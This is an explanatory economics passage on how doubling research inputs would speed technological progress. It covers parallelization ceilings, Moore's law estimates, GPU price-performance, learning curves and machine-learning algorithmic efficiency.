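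Write P for the largest research input that existing tools and methods can put to use. The simplest way to add it to the idea production function is

rate of progress = α × min(S, P)^λ × A^(−β)

where min(S, P) is the smaller of the two. A full doubling doubles S but leaves P where it was, because P depends mainly on existing knowledge. The first-day speed-up is then

- 2^λ if P is at least 2S,
- (P/S)^λ if P lies between S and 2S,
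- 1 if P is no larger than S.

Suppose λ is 0.75 and a field can make use of at most 3,000 equipped research teams.

| Teams before the doubling | Teams after | Teams that add to progress after | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1.68 |
| 2,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 | 1.36 |
| 4,000 | 8,000 | 3,000 | 1.00 |

A real ceiling would probably be less abrupt. Price's apple tree also has a ceiling, at 1,000 apples, but the pickers approach it gradually because each doubling helps less than the one before.

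Teams above the ceiling may become useful later if the ceiling rises. Suppose the field with 4,000 teams doubles to 8,000 while its ceiling rises from 3,000 by 5% a year. For nearly six years the doubling makes no difference, because the original 4,000 teams would have been enough to reach the ceiling. After that the doubled field has an advantage, and after about twenty years it can use all its teams. But if the original field would have grown by 5% a year anyway, it would always have had more teams than it could use, and the doubling would never help. The spare teams might work on raising the ceiling instead, although Trammell notes that this is itself research and faces the same constraints.

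Trammell applies the model to automated AI research, where better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. In the usual model, set out in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, this loop accelerates if r is above 1. With a ceiling, Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as effective research inputs, the usual result holds.
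- If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier, progress still explodes, but more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

In the formula above, progress keeps accelerating only if P grows faster than A^(β/λ), the amount of research needed to keep the pace constant as technology advances. In this model, estimates of r from past growth can therefore rule out an explosion on fixed inputs, but they cannot show that one would happen.

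Trammell argues that researchers cannot escape the ceiling by running every possible experiment at once, because there are too many. A model with ten trillion parameters, even at one bit each, has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. A store built with today's technology to hold them all would be so large that light could not cross it within the age of the universe. He does expect AI researchers to coordinate more easily than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their results directly. That could raise the ceiling a long way in one jump, but it would not remove it.

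### Whether a doubling reaches the ceiling

Trammell thinks that a shortage of inputs has usually limited research more than the difficulty of splitting it up, because parallelization technology has improved fast enough. If he is right, a mere doubling of inputs may well stay below the ceiling and have its full effect of 2^λ. This is his judgement, and he says hardly anyone has studied the question.

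The effective number of researchers has risen twentyfold since 1930, which lends him some support, because firms would hardly have kept paying researchers who added nothing. The ceiling must have risen a great deal, but it had decades to do so. At 4% a year, research inputs take more than seventeen years to double, and new instruments, software and ways of organising research appear in that time. A sudden doubling leaves no time for these to develop. The historical growth of research suggests that P kept up with S, but P may never have been as large as 2S.

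Firms' incentives are another reason to doubt that research is far below the ceiling. If an extra researcher earns a firm far more than the wages and equipment cost, the firm will keep hiring until the next researcher adds little. In Trammell's model, that happens at the ceiling. The fields where research is most profitable are therefore the most likely to have reached it already, while a field short of money would double its speed if its inputs doubled.

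An economy contains fields of both kinds. Suppose a fifth of all progress comes from fields at their ceiling and the rest from fields well below it, where λ = 0.75. Doubling all inputs would then speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.55. Someone who saw only the total would estimate λ at 0.63 and could not tell the effect of the ceiling from that of ordinary duplication. Telling them apart would require several successive increases in inputs, to see whether the response suddenly drops off. Trammell suggests trying this with larger and larger groups of AI agents.

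## Moore's law and how returns are read from history

Economists mostly estimate λ and β from decades in which research grew gradually, because nobody has suddenly doubled every input to a whole field. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors (the tiny switches that do a chip's calculations) on a computer's main processor doubles about every two years. This is continuous growth of about 35% a year.

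*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, working paper 2017, final version 2020) compared this growth with the research behind it. By their measure, research effort grew 6.8% a year from 1971 to 2014, ending 18 times as large. If the pace of progress were proportional to research effort, as in Romer's model, transistor counts would have been doubling every six weeks by 2014. Instead, the industry needed all that extra research to keep up its old pace.

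### How much research went into chips

Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment worldwide. They included Intel, Motorola, Texas Instruments and Samsung, as well as companies that have since declined, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. Leaving out the companies that declined would have made early research look too small and its growth too fast. In 1971, Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the total.

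They then divided each year's spending by the average income of American men with a college degree to get the effective number of researchers. Dividing by a wage partly accounts for differences in talent, because if companies hire the best researchers first and pay later recruits less, the later recruits add less to the total.

Many of these companies also do research unrelated to packing more transistors onto a processor. In 1970, 75% of Intel's patents were for semiconductors, but by 2010 only 8% were. Bloom and colleagues therefore measured research effort in several other ways, some of which count only a share of each company's spending, based on its patents. In every version, research effort grew at least eightfold.

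### What two growth rates can identify

In the semi-endogenous model, the long-run rate of progress g equals r × n, where n is the growth rate of research inputs. For chips, this gives

r = λ/β = g/n = 35% / 6.8% ≈ 5

Each doubling of research effort has therefore come with about five doublings of the number of transistors. Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method, because it needs only two average growth rates.

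The growth rates also give the time lead from a full doubling of research inputs. This lead equals the time research effort normally takes to double, which is ln 2 / 0.068, or about ten years. The number of transistors on a chip doubles about five times in ten years, so chips would eventually have over thirty times as many transistors as they would have had at the same date without the doubling.

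But the growth rates do not determine λ. If λ is 1, the 18-fold rise in effort would have made progress 18 times as fast, but an 18-fold rise in difficulty cancelled it out. If λ is 0.5, the same rise in effort would have made progress only about 4.2 times as fast (the square root of 18), and difficulty rose only 4.2-fold. Both cases produce 35% growth in every year from 1971 to 2014, so the two trends cannot distinguish them, even though they imply quite different effects from doubling all inputs.

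| Years after the doubling | Speed-up if λ = 1 | Time lead if λ = 1 | Speed-up if λ = 0.5 | Time lead if λ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 years | 1.41 | 0 years |
| 5 | 1.55 | 3.7 years | 1.33 | 1.8 years |
| 10 | 1.34 | 5.9 years | 1.26 | 3.3 years |
| 20 | 1.15 | 8.2 years | 1.17 | 5.5 years |
| Eventually | 1.00 | 10.2 years | 1.00 | 10.2 years |

The two versions eventually reach the same result, but this takes decades. Ten years after the doubling, a λ of 1 gives chips about eight times as many transistors as they would have had without it, and a λ of 0.5 gives them about three times as many.

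Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1, mainly because their measure of research effort already gives less weight to less talented recruits. Another reason is that a lower λ would reduce the fall in research productivity but not remove it. With λ = 0.75, research productivity in chips falls by 5.1% a year instead of 6.8%. They say that economists have no agreed value for λ. They also say that duplication and a shortage of talent could well reduce the gain if the world tried to double its research within a year, but less so if research grew gradually. Research effort in the chip industry took ten years to double, so even a good estimate of λ from that history could be too high immediately after a sudden doubling of all inputs.

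### How the count of companies changes the answer

The time lead depends only on how fast research effort grew, so it changes with the choice of companies.

| What counts as chip research | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | r | Time lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main measure | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 | 10 years |
| Each company's spending, scaled by its share of semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 | 14 years |
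| All spending by chip companies, with less weight on conglomerates and memory makers | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 | 9 years |
| Intel alone, scaled by its share of semiconductor patents | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 | 5 years |

Intel's figures mostly reflect its growth from a tiny company into a giant one. Erdil and colleagues warn more generally that when a field is new, a narrow measure of its research can grow far faster than a broad one because it starts from so little. For the industry as a whole, a time lead of 9 to 14 years is more reasonable.

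An r of about 5 is unusually high. With λ set to 1, Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 0.2 for transistors (r = 5), above 3 for the whole economy (r of about 0.3), and between 3.7 and 7.2 for the yields of corn, soybeans and wheat (r between 0.14 and 0.27). Research productivity fell fast for transistors despite the low β because the industry's research grew so much. Demand for better chips rose fast enough to pay for an ever larger research effort, and the resulting progress used up the easier improvements sooner.

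### Estimating λ from less steady data

To separate λ from β, an economist needs periods in which research effort and the level of technology did not rise together. If effort jumps while the technology is still at the same level, the change in pace reflects λ alone. The chip data cannot show such a change, because Bloom and colleagues assumed a pace of 35% throughout instead of measuring it year by year.

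Yearly data exist for the American economy as a whole, but they help little in estimating λ and β separately, because research effort and TFP rose together between 1948 and 2014, with a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues give a rule of thumb that if the correlation is ρ, N observations are worth only about N × (1 − ρ²) for this purpose. By that rule, these 67 years of data are worth about three.

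Their preferred method adds random noise to the idea production function and searches for the values of λ and β that make the observed path of technology most likely. To gauge the error, they refit the model to 100 resampled versions of the data. For the American economy, this gives

- λ = 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82
- β = 5.42, with a standard error of 2.51
- r = 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06, if λ is above zero.

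The estimate of r is fairly precise, but the estimate of λ is very imprecise. Values of λ within one standard error of the estimate imply first-day speed-ups from 1.4 to 4.4. In six of the 100 refits, λ was negative, which would mean that more research slows progress. A standard statistical test could not rule out λ = 0 (p = 0.13), so the data alone don't show that this measure of research affects TFP. Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who believes it does must have other reasons, and they say that a similar criticism applies to Bloom and colleagues' other cases.

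The method works better on Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers run huge numbers of test games to see whether proposed changes make it stronger, and the number of tests per day has varied a lot. Using tests as the research input, Erdil and colleagues estimate λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, with standard errors below 0.1, and r at about 0.8. Doubling the number of tests would thus make progress about 1.31 times as fast. This is one of the few usable estimates of λ from historical data, but it covers only testing. Doubling all research inputs would also double the number of programmers with ideas to test, so 1.31 may be too low.

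Stockfish also shows that the naive method can overestimate r. The program's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, which gives an r of 2.4, about three times the better estimate. The naive method is reliable only when progress has settled at its long-run rate. In the semi-endogenous model, a field that is still improving faster than that rate has an inflated ratio of growth rates, and its progress should gradually slow. Moore's law looks safer, because 35% growth for four decades suggests that the industry had settled. But this makes the assumption of constant growth more important, and the estimate of 5 is too high if growth was in fact drifting downwards.

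Some fields have only one usable figure for progress over a decade or two. For these, Erdil and colleagues start from very wide guesses about λ and β and narrow them with the available data. For computer vision, one of four software fields they treat this way, the central 90% of the resulting estimates runs from 0.8 to 2.4 for r and from 0.3 to 6.0 for λ. The data hardly limit λ, since the upper end of its range would mean a first-day speed-up of about 65, which is not credible.

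### Targets, demand and delays

Companies may adjust how much research they do in response to progress. Bloom and colleagues note that the chip industry often treats Moore's law as a target. Suppose companies spend whatever it takes to double the number of transistors every two years. The ratio of growth rates still gives r, because effort has to rise exactly fast enough to offset the growing difficulty. But better yearly data would no longer let us estimate λ, because the years of unusually high spending would be the years with unusually hard problems, and the extra research would seem to achieve nothing.

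Progress can also raise research spending. Better chips sell well, and a company that spends a fixed share of its sales on research will raise its budget even if the improvements came from somewhere else. The trends would look the same in that case, so the ratio measures the effect of research only if research drives progress. This is easier to accept for transistors than for TFP, since transistors don't get smaller unless somebody works out how to shrink them. But universities, materials scientists and software developers contributed as well as the 41 companies. If their research grew more slowly than the companies' did, total research effort grew by less than 6.8% a year and the time lead is longer than ten years.

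Erdil and colleagues point out that people put more effort into fields that look promising, which could bias the estimate of λ in either direction. The usual remedy is to find a factor that affects progress only by changing research effort. They looked for such a factor for Stockfish and did not find one.

If research takes five years to affect the chips on sale, the right input for 2014 is the effort of 2009. Effort was also growing at 6.8% a year five years earlier, so the delay changes neither r nor the final time lead. But the doubled world would see no speed-up in its products for the first five years, because the chips that arrive in that time come from research done before the doubling.

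### Guzey and colleagues' objections

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2021), object that the result depends on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, and on that definition researchers became 18 times less productive. If an idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, researchers became 64,197 times more productive, because processors were gaining transistors more than a million times as fast in 2014 as in 1971.

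The same equation produces both figures, though they look contradictory. With λ = 1 and β = 0.2, a given research effort yields smaller percentage improvements as the transistor count A rises, but the number of transistors it adds grows in proportion to A^0.8. A millionfold rise in A therefore makes researchers tens of thousands of times more productive by Guzey and colleagues' measure, which is about what they found. In their reply, Bloom and colleagues agree that ideas have no natural unit, but say they focus on exponential growth because it underlies the growth of living standards.

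The choice of unit changes r. A computer with twice as many transistors is not necessarily twice as useful. If usefulness rose only with the square root of the number of transistors, r would be about 2.5 instead of 5. The time lead, however, is the same in any unit. If the doubled world makes a chip in 2040 that the old world would have made in 2050, it is ten years ahead.

In the same essay, Guzey and colleagues also dispute the 18-fold rise in effort. They make four adjustments, each of which they consider not implausible, and end up with half as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. The first two reduce the rise from 18-fold to fourfold. The third divides that by four because companies had to hire less able people as the profession grew. Dividing by a wage should already allow for this, but they argue that pay differs much less than ability does. The fourth halves the result because the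 companies have become older and more bureaucratic.

Bloom and colleagues reply by asking whether anyone really believes that the number of constant-quality researchers working on Moore's law was the same in 1975 and 2005. Guzey and colleagues also think it extremely unlikely that research effort stayed constant, but they argue that the estimate is fragile.

The estimate is fragile, but the adjustments all raise the expected gain from a full doubling. If research effort rose only fourfold, it grew by 3.2% a year, which makes r about 11 and the time lead about 21 years. If it did not rise at all, then constant effort sustained constant growth, as in Romer's model, where a full doubling speeds up progress forever. So if Guzey and colleagues are right about the data, the lasting gain from a doubling is larger than Bloom and colleagues' figures imply. Bureaucracy reduces what researchers achieve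 without changing how many there are. Adjusting for it means that growing difficulty explains less of the fall in their productivity, so β is again lower.

They also object that no study of a single technology can show how fast technology in general would advance. Two centuries ago, Bloom and colleagues would have had to study mechanical gears, and no trend in gears would have predicted the transistor. Doubling all research inputs would also double the search for the transistor's successor. If that successor then arrives sooner, the lasting gain for computing is larger than the history of transistors alone suggests.

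### Counting equipment as well as researchers

A full doubling includes laboratories and machines, but Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) argue in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* that most estimates leave them out. They studied research across the American economy from 1968 to 2019, measuring output by the number of new patent applications. The number of researchers grew by 2.1% a year and the stock of research capital by 3.4%. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two at between 0.7 and 0.8, so extra researchers are a poor replacement for missing equipment.

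When they count capital as an input, they find no long-run fall in research productivity. It declined until the 1980s, rose until about 2010 and then began to decline again. They conclude that finding ideas takes more sophisticated equipment and that equipment has been scarce, not simply that ideas have become harder to find.

Their preferred estimates imply that doubling the number of researchers alone would raise the number of new patents by about 57%, starting from average conditions in the period. Doubling capital as well would raise it by 100%, but only because their formula assumes that doubling both inputs doubles new patents, which amounts to setting λ to 1. The 57% rests partly on their assumption that capital accounts for a third of research income, but it fits the general point that adding only researchers achieves much less than increasing all inputs.

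They also tried a version with no capital in which the exponent on researchers could take any value. The estimate was 1.43, which means that doubling the number of researchers would produce 2.7 times as many patents. This version fits the data poorly, and the exponent is probably so high because it includes the effect of equipment and methods that improved as the number of researchers grew. An exponent estimated from headcounts can therefore be too high as well as too low.

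Growiec and colleagues' finding of no long-run fall depends on measuring output by the number of new patents, whereas Moore's law is about percentage growth. When they use growth in TFP instead, researchers' productivity falls by about 2.5% a year and capital's falls too, much as Bloom and colleagues would expect. Their measure of capital is also an imperfect measure of equipment, because it consists partly of past labour. They build it from the national accounts' figures for investment in research, writing off 15% of the stock each year, and those figures value research at what it costs, including researchers' pay.

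For Moore's law, the objection is weaker than it first seems, because Bloom and colleagues measured spending, which also pays for equipment. Growth rates from Growiec and colleagues allow a rough check. If researchers count for two thirds of research input and capital for one third, total American research input grew by 2.5% a year. Research spending divided by researchers' wages, which is close to Bloom and colleagues' measure, also grew by about 2.5% a year. Either figure gives a time lead of about 28 years for American research as a whole, compared with 33 years using the headcount alone.

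The match might be worse for chips. If the price of laboratory equipment fell relative to wages, as the price of computers did, each dollar bought more equipment over time, and dividing spending by a wage doesn't account for this. Real research inputs would then have grown by more than 6.8% a year. If they grew by 8% a year, for example, r would be 4.4 and the time lead just under nine years.

### After 2014

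Bloom and colleagues' figures end in 2014. For the old relation to have held until 2026, transistor counts would have had to double six more times, to 64 times their 2014 level, and research effort would have had to rise to about 2.3 times its 2014 level, or roughly 40 times its 1971 level. Because the figures don't show whether either happened, applying an r of 5 to the chip industry of 2026 is an extrapolation.

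In 2017, people were already debating whether Moore's law was slowing down. Bloom and colleagues remarked that there always seems to be such a debate, and that a slowdown would only strengthen their case, because even more research would be producing even less progress. With constant exponents, research effort that grows by 6.8% a year should sustain 35% annual growth in transistor counts indefinitely. If that growth falls while effort keeps growing at the old rate, then either improvements are becoming harder to find more quickly than before, or the industry has more researchers than it can usefully employ at once. In either case, the lasting gain from doubling all research inputs would be smaller than the record from 1971 to 2014 implies.

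The time lead may also differ from the historical ten years. If a boom in demand for chips makes the industry's research grow by 14% a year, a full doubling puts the industry only five years ahead. If research growth slows to 3.5% a year, the same doubling eventually puts it twenty years ahead.

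## GPU price-performance and the effect of a larger market

Price-performance measures how much computation a chip does per dollar of its price, which a transistor count does not show. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) reports it, adjusted for inflation, for graphics processing units (GPUs), the main type of chip used to train AI systems. Because price-performance depends on price as well as technology, a change in demand can alter it without any new invention.

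### The trend

In 2022, Epoch AI collected the prices and specifications of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Their price-performance rose by about 33% a year, doubling every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72). For the 26 GPUs commonly used in machine learning, the doubling time was 2.07 years (95% confidence interval 1.54 to 3.13), but that interval is too wide to show that they improved faster than the rest.

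Epoch AI's latest estimate is that the performance per dollar of AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025 grew by 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because the older one counts each chip model once, while the newer one gives more weight to the chips buyers spent the most on.

The newer estimate covers only twelve quarters, and growth was uneven. Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's new generation of chips. But a longer comparison gives a similar rate. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. That makes it about 37 times as cost-effective, or 49% a year over nine years. Two chips can't establish a trend, but the comparison suggests that the newer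 estimate doesn't just reflect one good generation.

### Why it differs from Moore's law

Transistor counts that double every two years grow 41% a year. In the older data, GPU price-performance grew more slowly than that, and in the newer data it grew faster, because it also depends on chip design, number formats, memory and profit margins.

Raw operations per second rose by only about 20% a year, according to Epoch AI's hardware database. Designers gained more by adding tensor cores, circuits specialised for the matrix multiplications in AI models, and by using numbers with fewer bits, which take less circuitry to multiply. The 49% figure adjusts for shorter numbers by multiplying each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that does twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones gets the same score for both.

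Transistors account for little of a GPU's price. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the memory in a B200, a Blackwell chip, at $2,900 and the logic die, which does the calculations, at $900. The chip sells for $30,000 to $40,000. If the logic die were free and Nvidia passed on the saving, the price would fall by at most 3%, so better transistors help buyers almost entirely by letting each chip do more.

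Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component spending on AI chips from four large designers rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Faster memory makes a chip more useful by keeping its computing units supplied with data. But the 49% figure uses peak performance, which assumes that the data always arrives in time, so better memory raises the measured price but not the measured performance.

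The B200's selling price implies a gross margin of about 80%. Part of this margin pays for research, which the $6,400 production cost leaves out. If Nvidia accepted a margin of 60% instead, the price would halve and price-performance would double with no change in the technology. Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300, partly because Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners, not what an outside customer would pay.

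### How fast the research behind GPUs has grown

As with Moore's law, the final time lead from a full doubling is the time that research inputs normally take to double. Several kinds of company do the research behind GPUs:

- designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Google
- foundries, chiefly TSMC, which manufacture chips to other companies' designs
- memory makers, chiefly Samsung, SK hynix and Micron
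- equipment makers such as ASML, which builds the machines that print circuits on silicon.

The closest available totals cover the world's semiconductor companies but not the equipment makers. These companies spent $56.0 billion on research in 2014, according to Design & Reuse's *Top Semiconductor R&D Leaders Ranked for 2014* (2015), and $68.4 billion in 2020, according to Evertiq's *Industry R&D spending to rise 4% after 2020 record*. TechSpot reports that the 20 largest companies spent nearly $99 billion in 2024. Particle.news' *Samsung’s 71% R&D Surge Reshapes Chip Spending Rankings* puts their share of the industry's research spending at about 96%, so the total was about $103 billion.

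TSMC's research spending is a narrower measure that runs to 2025. It rose from NT$71 billion in 2016 (Stock Alarm, *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited*) to NT$246 billion in 2025 (TSMC, *Consolidated Financial Statements*).

The table adjusts for rising wages, as Bloom and colleagues did, by subtracting 3.5% a year, the assumed growth rate of researchers' pay. All rates are continuously compounded.

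| What counts as research | Period | Growth in spending per year | Growth after allowing for pay | Final time lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All chip companies | 2014–2024 | 6.1% | 2.6% | 27 years |
| All chip companies | 2020–2024 | 10.2% | 6.7% | 10 years |
| TSMC alone | 2016–2025 | 13.8% | 10.3% | 7 years |

The industry total includes much work on phones, cars and ordinary computers, which probably hides faster growth in research on AI chips. TSMC's research has probably grown faster than the field's, as Intel's did. About ten years is a reasonable central estimate, but the data are also consistent with seven years or more than twenty.

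The totals are also uncertain. A 17% rise to $103 billion in 2024 implies about $88 billion for 2023, but TechInsights' *Americas’ Chip Suppliers Continue to Dominate R&D Spending* reports that Intel's $16.0 billion was 16% of the industry's research spending that year, which implies about $100 billion. Including the missing equipment makers could raise or lower the estimate. For the decade as a whole, the assumed growth in pay matters most, since reducing it from 3.5% to 2.5% shortens the 27 years to 19.

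Research spending has recently grown much faster. Nvidia's rose by 47% in 2024, and TSMC's rose by 21% in 2025. If all the research behind GPUs kept growing at TSMC's 2025 rate, doubling it would put the field less than five years ahead.

With price-performance doubling every 2.46 years, a ten-year lead would eventually make GPUs about 17 times as cost-effective as they would otherwise be at the same date. This corresponds to returns to research of about 4, slightly below the 5 for transistors. At the 1.7-year doubling time, the gain would be nearly 60-fold, but this assumes designers keep finding improvements as large as tensor cores.

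### Wright's law

Doubling the economy also doubles the number of chips that factories make, and manufacturers tend to get better at making things the more they have made. In 1936, Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of building a given aeroplane falls as a power of the number already built. Wright's law, in its general form, is

cost = c × Z^(−b)

where Z is cumulative production, the total number of units made so far, c is a constant, and b measures how fast costs fall with experience. Each doubling of Z multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, for example, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%.

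In a full doubling, factories immediately produce twice as much per year, but cumulative production starts at the same level as before. Suppose production had been doubling every five years and costs fall by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production.

| Years after the doubling | Cumulative production compared with the old path | Cost compared with the old path | Time lead in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
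| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 0.96 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 0.88 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 1.75 | 0.84 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 1.94 | 0.81 | 4.8 |
| Eventually | 2.00 | 0.80 | 5.0 |

On the first day, costs start to fall twice as fast as before. The speed-up then fades, and the doubled world ends up five years ahead, which is how long production normally takes to double. Research with λ = 1 follows the same pattern.

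For AI chips, the lead gained from experience alone would be short. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If experience grows at the same rate, it doubles every nine months, so doubling production would put manufacturers nine months ahead. If experience instead grows as fast as spending on AI chips, which rose by 63% in 2025, the lead would be about 17 months.

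A larger market also gives companies more reason to do research, but doubling all inputs already includes doubling research. The doubling also doesn't make chips cheaper by spreading research costs over more sales, because those costs double too. Nvidia spent 10.8% of its 2024 revenue on research, and that percentage stays the same if research spending and revenue both double.

### The wartime test

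Costs usually fall as cumulative production rises, but this doesn't prove that experience lowers them. Cheaper products sell better, so falling costs can cause the rise in production. Costs may also fall over time for reasons unrelated to the product, such as better machine tools from another industry. These explanations are hard to separate because production often grows at a steady percentage rate, which makes the logarithm of cumulative production rise almost linearly with time.

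Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used American military production in the Second World War to get around both problems. Military needs drove demand much more than prices did. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and production later levelled off and fell. Monthly output of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 in September 1943 and then dropped sharply. Cumulative production therefore grew very unevenly, which made its effect on costs easier to distinguish from that of time.

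They assembled three sets of data: labour hours per unit for 152 series of aircraft, ships and vehicles; early and late unit costs for 523 military products; and contract prices for branches of the War Department. For each set, they estimated how much costs fell with cumulative production, first without a steady monthly trend and then with one.

| Data | Fall per doubling of cumulative production, ignoring time | Fall per doubling, allowing for time | Share of the total fall due to the time trend |
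| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labour hours | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and the passage of time contributed roughly equally. The result for labour hours is the most robust. For contract prices, the effect of experience disappears when each branch has its own time trend, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out the original result.

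This is good evidence that extra production can lower costs, but it doesn't show how. The data don't include monthly figures for research on each product, so the measured effect of experience may include the effect of research that grew along with production. Wartime factories also made huge numbers of nearly identical products. The design of Boeing's B-17 bomber, for example, barely changed after the first 134 of 6,981 aircraft. Nvidia replaces its designs every few years, so less of what factories learn from one chip may carry over to the next.

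In a full doubling, the time trend would speed up too, because it partly reflects progress in other industries, which would also have twice the researchers and equipment. Ordering twice as many GPUs while the rest of the economy stayed the same would not have this effect.

If research and production experience both contribute to progress, the combined lead is the average of their separate leads, weighted by their shares of progress. For example, if three quarters of the progress in GPUs comes from research, with a lead of ten years, and a quarter comes from experience, with a lead of nine months, the combined lead is about 7.7 years. A ten-year estimate that attributes all progress to research is therefore too high if experience matters and production is growing faster than research.

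### Better technology and higher prices

Doubling all inputs leaves chips no scarcer, because supply doubles along with demand. In 2025 and 2026, by contrast, demand surged and supply could not keep up.

DRAM is the main type of working memory in computers. Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026), citing the market research firm TrendForce, reports that contract prices for conventional DRAM rose by 45–50% in the last quarter of 2025. Samsung and SK hynix shipped only slightly more memory than in the previous quarter, and Micron shipped about 4% less. According to TrendForce figures in IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%*, prices rose by about another 80% in the second quarter of 2026 and 40% in the third.

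Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026) explains that manufacturers had moved production towards memory for AI servers and could increase total shipments mainly by processing more silicon wafers. Supply of the other parts is also slow to respond. TSMC has to plan with its customers at least two to three years ahead, according to DIGITIMES.

Higher memory prices can reduce price-performance even if the technology stays the same. If the memory in a B200 tripled in price and Nvidia passed on only the extra cost, a $35,000 chip would cost $40,800, and its price-performance would fall by 14%. The memory in AI chips is sold under separate contracts, so its price may rise less than that of ordinary DRAM. Epoch AI's 49% estimate would not show such a fall, because its data end in 2025 and it keeps the price of most chips fixed after launch.

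Shortages can also change a GPU's design. IT之家 reports that Nvidia was considering 8 layers of memory instead of 12 in each stack on its planned Rubin Ultra chip. Each GPU would have a third less memory, but the same supply of memory chips could support 50% more GPUs. If all inputs doubled, including the supply of memory chips, Nvidia could make twice as many GPUs with all 12 layers.

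## Machine-learning software progress

Training an AI model gets cheaper as chips improve and as developers improve the software, which includes the model's design, the training procedure, the choice of data and the code that keeps the chips in use. The usual measure of software progress is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If last year's methods need 1,000 chips for a month to reach some score and this year's need 500 of the same chips for a month, algorithmic efficiency has doubled.

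The research inputs behind machine-learning software have grown two- to threefold a year, whereas those behind Moore's law grew by about 7% a year. Doubling all inputs would therefore put software roughly seven to ten months ahead of its old schedule, compared with about ten years for transistors. Researchers disagree about how fast efficiency is rising, what r is and how much compute matters, but these disagreements have little effect on the lead.

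### How fast efficiency is rising

In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the trend from more than 200 evaluations of language models between 2012 and 2023. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss (how badly it predicts the next word of a text) from its size and its training data:

loss = E + c₁ / N^p + c₂ / D^q

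Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues treated better algorithms as extra parameters and text, multiplying N and D by factors that grow exponentially with publication date. If a model from 2020 does better than a model from 2015 of the same size with the same data, the formula attributes the difference to algorithms. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is the sum of the two factors' growth rates.

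Ho and colleagues fitted many versions of this formula. Together, the fits imply that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with an interval of about 2 to 22 months. The central estimate is equivalent to a threefold gain per year, and the slow end to a gain of about 1.5-fold. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fast end.

Their estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but they did not directly observe a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data. They also compared progress before and after several cutoff years and found a pronounced change of pace only at the start of 2017. This gives some support to assuming a steady growth rate, which the simple ratio method for estimating r requires.

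Later estimates differ widely. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) collect several in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper on whether AI systems could speed up their own development. Some of these estimates cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and others cover the whole development process.

| What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Time to double |
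| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 8 months |
| Training a model to match GPT-2, 2019–2026 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 21 months |
| Pretraining at the largest scale | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Whole process, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 7 months |
| Whole process, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 4 months |

The second row comes from a 700-fold fall in the time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The two rows that separate small models from large ones come from Hans Gundlach and colleagues. Parker Whitfill and colleagues made the 2025 estimate for the whole process, and Anson Ho made the 2026 one. Estimates of recent progress are especially uncertain because developers' use of training compute since 2024 is poorly documented.

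### Improvements that need large computers

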